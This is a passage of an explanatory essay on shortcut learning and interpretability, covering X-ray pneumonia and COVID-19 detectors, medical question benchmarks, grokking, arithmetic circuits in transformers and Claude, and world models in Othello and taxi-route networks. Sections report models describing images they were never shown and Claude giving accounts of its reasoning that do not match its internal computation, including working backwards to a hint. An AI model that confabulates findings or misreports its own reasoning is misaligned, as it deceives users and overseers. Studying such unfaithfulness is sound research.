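| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

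The more the hospital revealed about the disease, the better the network scored at home, and none of that improvement carried over to Indiana.

The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Pooling the original data did not clearly hurt performance in Indiana, where the pooled network scored 0.815 and the networks each trained on a single hospital's data scored 0.725 and 0.756. But pooling clearly made the network's score on X-rays from its training hospitals a poor predictor of its score in Indiana.

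Training and using a network in a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their images without error. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### The COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. This is the two-hospital example with disease rates of 100% and 0%, so any difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly.

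DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. They built a second dataset from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital.

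DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives 0.5, so switching datasets removed roughly half of the networks' advantage over guessing. The other nine network designs that the team tried also did much worse on the dataset they weren't trained on.

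To find out which marks the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues combined three methods:

1. They made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also picked out the left/right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.
2. They trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. The generators changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.
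3. They edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, they exchanged the markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's estimate that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches raised it more.

The third method is the most convincing because it changes one thing and measures the effect. A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features in those parts the network is using.

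When the researchers removed one shortcut by cropping away the outer part of each image, where the markers usually are, the networks did no better on outside images, probably because many other cues also revealed the source. Networks trained on better data, with positive and negative images from the same hospitals and the same period, scored 0.80 on outside images, up from 0.70, with about a twentieth as many pictures. The way people assemble the data may also matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the label in COVIDx, a collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

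A test at an outside hospital can still miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. In both of DeGrave's datasets, men were more likely than women to be positive, and networks could determine a patient's sex from the X-ray. Treatment can also create a shortcut. Doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, and some networks learned to detect the drain. That might work at every hospital, but it wouldn't help find a collapsed lung that nobody has diagnosed yet.

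### Systems that kept their accuracy

Some systems do perform well on new patients. The network in *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* had an AUC of 0.9949 on its first group of patients and 0.9835 on a second. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* describes a commercial product that had an AUC of 0.923 on 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. It flagged 95.4% of the pneumonia cases and cleared 66.0% of the other patients. But two radiologists had decided which patients counted as cases by reading the same X-rays, so the study measured agreement with radiologists. DeGrave writes that a few medical AI systems have shown a meaningful benefit in prospective trials, which follow patients from the time the system is in use. Only a few of the devices approved by the US regulator have such evidence.

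Designers can also train a network to avoid a known shortcut. The X-ray beam can pass through the chest from front to back or back to front, and staff often use the first view for patients too ill to stand. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a network whose predictions did not depend on the view and that did better at outside hospitals than the standard version. The method only works for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and conditions can change even within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 network whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients at the same institution.

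Cues that are unfamiliar to doctors may also carry real information. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays and other scans. DeGrave knows of no physician who has done this, and notes that a search for the cue found no clear explanation. Like the invisible patterns in photographs, such cues could reveal signs of disease that doctors miss. Cues to race could also give a network another shortcut where disease rates differ between racial groups. A network's accuracy score doesn't show whether it is using signs of disease or a shortcut.

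### Medical questions without the picture

Multimodal models can also find shortcuts in the wording of the question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*, with and without the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | *NEJM*, with image | *NEJM*, without | *JAMA*, with image | *JAMA*, without |
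|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

Much of this may not be a shortcut, because the questions describe the patient and a good doctor could answer some from the description alone. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the image, GPT-4o usually declined to answer, as a doctor should, so it scored 3.4%.

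Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score without the image to 32.0%. Its score with the image rose to 70.9%, a change small enough to be chance. The researchers also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct, and GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpreted the drop as brittleness. Some of the new images may also have been harder. But GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time, whereas a model that ignored the images would have kept giving the old one.

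Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for clues in the wording of the questions. Across 13 open-model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with the complete question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. One clue was that the correct option was sometimes the longest. Evening out the option lengths in 306 questions lowered the models' accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

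Models often describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures they had not attached, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. *Hearsay* (2026) found that models' diagnoses without an image vary with the demographic details in the text. Carnegie Mellon University reports that GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients in its chest X-ray questions.

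Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that many of the test's answers can be predicted from its wording, but not that the larger models used the same clues.

They then deleted every question that any of three leading models had answered correctly without the image. On a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This drop exaggerates the problem, because the deletion also removes questions that a model got right by luck without the image but could have answered properly with it.

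The critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the Stanford paper "damning". Asadi was milder, telling Live Science in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* that models are "very good at interpreting images" but also very good at convincing people. By late 2026, newer models had replaced most of the models tested, and researchers had begun to work on the fault. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) changes the training objective so that a model declines when the image is blank or wrong.

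### What radiologists miss

Radiologists make mistakes that look just as absurd. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules, small lumps that can be early cancers. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

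This was a lapse of attention. The radiologists were looking for small round spots, and all of them could see the gorilla when the researchers showed them the scan again. A network that relies on the left/right marker lacks the ability to recognise what it missed, so showing it the scan again will not help. Radiologists also tend to overlook a second abnormality after finding the first, which is likewise a failure to finish the search.

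Expectations cause errors that are closer to a shortcut. Egglin and Feinstein (1996), in *Context Bias*, had radiologists read the same images of lung arteries in two batches, one in which blood clots were common and one in which they were rare. The radiologists found about 75% of the clots in these images when they read them in the first batch and 60% in the second. The difference must have come from the other images in each batch, much as the pneumonia network's scores depended partly on the hospital. But a radiologist who moves to a hospital with little pneumonia can ask about the local rate and adjust, while the network will keep using the rate it infers from the images until somebody notices and retrains it.

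## Adding numbers inside a network

In the photograph and X-ray studies, researchers worked out a network's rule mostly from its mistakes. Addressing the complaint that nobody can read what networks learn, and so nobody can predict where they will fail, requires studies that follow the calculation itself. Arithmetic suits such studies well because everyone agrees on the intended solution, and in some small networks researchers have traced nearly the whole calculation from question to answer. They call a part of a network traced in this way a circuit.

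### Memorising first, generalising much later

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on part of the table for an operation like this and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to fill in the missing cells from patterns in the others.

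In Power and colleagues' best-known run, the network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training half right within 1,000 steps of gradient descent. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of that half right. Stopping the run at 10,000 steps would have suggested that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

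The delay before generalisation depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. With plenty of training data, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rises more or less together. Near the minimum data needed, cutting the data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% in one task. For one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

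Simpler systems also show a late jump in accuracy, so the jump need not be a moment of insight. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in several other statistical methods, including linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Finding out what a network has learned by the end requires examining its internals.

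### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a transformer with a single layer that had learned addition modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right. Nanda and colleagues found that it adds by rotating a point around a circle:

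1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = k × 360° / 113 and k is a whole number. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c a score that is highest when the angle of c matches the total:

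   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. Putting these into the identities gives a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, the values for 60°. This is right because 270° + 150° = 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. The answer 2 is at 60° and scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. Cosine and sine repeat after a full turn, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder.

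With 113 numbers and k = 1, neighbouring answers would be only about 3° apart, and an answer that was off by one would score 0.998. The network instead runs five of these clocks at different speeds, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answers next to it score about −2. An answer that is off by 8 scores almost 1 on the k = 14 clock, but its total across all five is only about 1.4.

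### Testing the account by removing parts

A pattern in a network's activity may play no part in producing its answer, so Nanda and colleagues tested the five frequencies by removing parts of the network's outputs. Removing any one of the frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

The network's last step should need only ten patterns of activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers deleted those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. The remaining 79 neurons fit such formulas less well, so the account is very good but not quite complete.

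Once the researchers knew which frequencies to look for, they could check how much the network relied on them at each stage of training. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation circuit gradually took over the training pairs, although the test score hardly moved. The test score rose sharply only after that, as the network lost the memorised answers between 9,400 and about 14,000 passes.

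Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The rotation circuit fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. This is another example of the bias towards simple rules, but here the simple rule is also the intended one. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar restraint. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so other influences can produce the same result.

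### A second procedure with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some followed the procedure above, which the researchers call the Clock, and others used a different one, the Pizza. Both procedures place the numbers on circles, but the Pizza in effect averages the two points and checks which line through the centre the midpoint lies on.

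On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7, including 1 + 1 and 10 + 4, so that line represents the answer 2. The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

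The researchers used this weakness to tell the procedures apart. The score of the right answer should fall as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for 75.4%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with that one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

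Which procedure a network learns depends on its design. The Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which the attention mechanism in a standard transformer makes easy. The Pizza does not need this multiplication, and it appeared in a network whose attention the researchers had made constant. Some networks learned neither procedure and instead arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

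Later work has also found similarities between networks' solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these solutions are versions of one algorithm when described abstractly enough. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures also generalises late and uses the same trigonometric identities. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that small transformers trained only on addition learn a shared and nearly perfect algorithm, although those trained only on subtraction are less accurate.

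### Many partial rules in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and its circuits are much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, including Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of a model affect the answer, they ran it on one problem, replaced the activity of a single part with its activity from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded how far the answer shifted. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it normally gets right. In the later layers, where the model forms its answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

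Most of these neurons follow a simple partial rule. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, the first neuron is active along with one that favours answers ending in 8 and another that favours answers below 165. Only 158 fits all three rules, though no single rule identifies it. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics". It is more general than a memorised table of sums but less reliable than the method children learn at school.

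An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to some rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other problems. The damage was limited because several rules support each answer. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more rules than the ones it got right, but their rules pushed less strongly towards the correct answer. The researchers had expected the model to make mistakes where too few rules applied.

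In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published saved copies from throughout training, these rules built up gradually, with no sign of an earlier method that they replaced. So the model does not seem to have memorised first and generalised later, as the small networks did. The study has two limitations. The researchers wrote the list of rule types themselves, so they may have missed a more unified method that looks strange to people. The models they studied also process a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes digit-by-digit methods hard to use.

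Other researchers see a more unified method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models represent each number as a point on a helix, a shape that combines circles, as in the Clock, with a straight line that represents the number's size. To add a and b, the models combine their helices into the helix for a + b. At some layers, a nine-parameter description of the models' activity based on this helix fitted better than a general-purpose description with 27 dimensions.

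### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, makes the two accounts look more compatible. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for the model in which up to 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, whereas a feature usually responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others when the model added 36 and 59.

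The researchers found that the network adds 36 and 59 using calculations that run in parallel. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. Another works out only the last digit, but exactly: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The step from 6 and 9 to 5 relies on features that work like entries in an addition table. A single feature responds when the separate contributions of the two numbers add up to more than a threshold, so it cannot detect only the pairs that add up to 5. If it responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these pairs contain the same four numbers and so have the same total contribution. The model therefore needs an intermediate stage, which the table entries provide.

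To check this account, the researchers suppressed individual features in the original model. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the correct tens digit. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92. The two calculations are clearly separable, but the account does not predict every result.

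Ameisen and colleagues regard their findings as broadly consistent with the bag of heuristics account. They also describe the features as rough and exact versions of the trigonometric method, though some features, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit a description based on circles.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), shows that the model uses the same parts outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a list of astronomical observations. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model had to predict that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature was active again in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose numbering counts from 1959, so that volume came out in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model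 predicted 1998. Neither a memorised list of sums nor a rule tied to the plus sign would do this.

Later work has extended these accounts and exposed some of their limits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, sequences that start again once they reach the end, although a circular representation would seem more natural. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds partial rules in a related task, comparing quantities, but cautions that its methods cannot rule out an exact calculation and that a model may contain both.

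*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards, with extra training in arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each number from the model's internal activity, but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. The most damaging result is that accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training, even when the internal representation of numbers improved. A child who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length on paper, so by this report's definition the model had learned a shortcut.

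### How models and people explain their methods

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The circuit that produced 95 used the same rough and exact calculations as before, without carrying. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but had to learn to do sums in one go without such guidance.

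Claude's written working sometimes does match its internal computation. When it wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When the task was the cosine of a large number, the working sometimes included a calculation that they found no trace of inside the network. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hint. The written working looked equally plausible in all three cases.

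People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their judgements with a plausible theory of what usually causes such judgements, rather than by observing the actual cause. Anthropic's explanation of Claude's answer is similar.

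In arithmetic, though, people are better at reporting their methods. The psychologist Robert Siegler found in the 1980s that young children mix several ways of adding. The same child might remember one answer, count up from the larger number for the next and break a third problem into easier ones. Averaging the children's response times had made it look as if they all used one method. Siegler uncovered the mixture partly by asking the children what they had done, and their response times fitted their reports. Using a mixture of methods therefore doesn't show that a learner lacks understanding. Unlike Claude, however, the children could report their methods with some accuracy.

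### Unreadable does not mean not understood

The modular addition networks show most clearly that a solution may be good even when nobody can read it. In 2022, nobody knew how these networks worked. A year later, Nanda and colleagues had written down the formulas. The researchers' tools had changed, but such networks still learned the same thing. Even before anyone could read them, the networks gave the right answer for nearly every pair of numbers, including the 70% they had never seen. Under Freeborn's definition, which requires a model that the system itself can use, there is a good case that such a network understands its very small domain.

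Being able to read a network's rules also doesn't show that the network adds correctly. Researchers can now read many of the partial rules in Llama3-8B, and it still gets some sums wrong. But reading a solution does help predict failures, which is the practical worry behind the complaint. Zhong and colleagues could tell from the Pizza procedure which pairs of numbers would cause trouble. For Llama, researchers needed an ordinary test with longer numbers to find the failure on larger problems.

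Reading a network's circuits can also show whether a right answer came from a shortcut. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The circuit went through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not named, rather than linking the listed symptoms directly to visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder that the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was one textbook case and that other medical questions produced messier circuits.

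Nobody has measured what share of a large model's behaviour researchers have traced, but it must be tiny. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their stand-in model also does not explain why the original's attention moves information from one word to another. For a smaller model, the best stand-in chose the same next word as the original only half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the situation to that of a gardener who can grow a tomato plant without knowing how it works. Anthropic estimated that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort, while the reasoning that newer models write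 out before they answer can run to thousands of words.

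## Othello boards, street maps and planetary orbits

In its first training stage, a language model only has to predict the next item in a sequence. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches it anything about the world that produced the sequence. A world model is an internal representation of how a domain is structured and how it changes, which a system can use for more than one task. Nobody can write down the true world model behind everything people write, so researchers look for world models in small networks trained on a world whose rules are fully known, such as a board game.

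### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs that may be several squares away and may have changed colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3. It never saw a board, and nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to C5 or that the discs have two colours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games does not explain this, because a network trained without one of the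 four possible opening moves made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

The researchers trained probes to read the board from the network's activity, to test whether the network kept track of it. After each move, every layer of the network holds 512 numbers, from which a probe predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible answer and picks the one with the highest sum. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, while probes with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7%.

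Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random weights, which tests whether a flexible probe could work out the board by itself from traces of the moves. These probes were wrong about more than 25% of squares, so most of the computation must have happened in the trained network.

The decisive experiment tested whether the network uses this information, by changing the internal board:

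1. The researchers gave the network the start of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. They adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a different colour on one square.
3. They let the network finish its calculation from the altered numbers.
4. They compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

After the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors. The edit also worked for 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. The network cannot have learned the legal moves for those boards from examples, so it must have a way of working out moves from a board.

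### A simpler code and many local rules

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for colour had failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which gives a probe for "black" contradictory examples. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for black and white. Editing the board also became simpler, because adding one fixed set of numbers at each layer changed a disc's owner. The predicted moves then matched the edited board with only 0.10 errors per position.

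The network's internal board explains only part of what it does. In the second half of a game, the network often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a cruder rule may be enough by then, because more of the remaining empty squares are legal. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, so the network seems to use both the board and the cruder rule.

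The network's method for working out the board is also untidy. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes many rules that each cover a small part of the board. When a player moves to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards one owner. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct it. Other neurons mainly track how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are almost never legal early on. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a collection of such rules, though they could not exclude a single compact algorithm as well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since used decision trees to automate the search for neurons that follow such rules.

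Readers of the interim report replied that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes many local checks in sequence, and that these would look like unrelated rules if they all ran at once. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it cannot replay the game one move at a time. These objections seem right to me, though limited. A network can use local rules to compute the board, so finding such rules does not show that it has no representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found the board in other networks. They trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

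### Streets that do not exist

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They generated routes from records of taxi rides and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets.

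Both networks did very well on the usual measures. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible, even for pairs of places not in its training data. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from that network 91% of the time and from the random-walk network 99%.

However, legal moves can be weak evidence that a model keeps track of the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A move is legal if the column is not full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

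They therefore proposed a test that covers more of the route ahead. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection and it has the same destination, the same onward routes are open to it, so a network with the right map should accept the same continuations after either route. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The true map scores 1 on this test. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. A second test measures whether a network can tell two places apart by recognising routes that are possible from one but not the other. The random-walk network recognised nearly all of these routes, and the shortest-route network recognised only 20%.

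The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, keeping every intersection in its real position. The map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not explain the faults in the network's map.

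Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network had clearly learned a shortcut, since a driver who knows the streets can cope with a wrong turn. The random-walk network was far more robust. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their tests to Othello. The network trained on random games did well and coped with forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed almost at once. Experts and efficient drivers rarely get into odd situations, so records of their games and routes contain little information about how to recover.

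### A good map and a lost driver

When the map reconstructed from a network's routes looks strange, the network's internal map may be wrong, or the network may have a good map but lose track of its position on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the inside of the random-walk network and concluded that it mostly loses track of its position.

The researchers could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced its internal code for the taxi's position with the code for a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when given the code for a random intersection.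 The network also represents the direction of the destination. Removing this representation left its moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places.

The errors arose because the network represents more than 4,500 intersections with far fewer independent directions of activity, which makes their codes overlap. In training, routes began nine moves from the destination, but in the map-drawing test the typical distance was 32 moves. When the taxi was on a long route and still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakened, and the code for another intersection could become stronger. The network then sometimes chose a turn that was legal at the other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Many of these mix-ups did not produce an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes.

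This changes how the two-route test should be interpreted. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the network had placed both routes at the correct intersection. The failures arose later, along the continuations. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position signal, the test score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of successful detour routes from 63% to 72%.

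Many failures remain despite these improvements, so a weak position signal may not be the only fault. The defence also does not apply to the shortest-route network, where only 12.7% of intersections could be identified with the same accuracy, so the original verdict seems right for that network.

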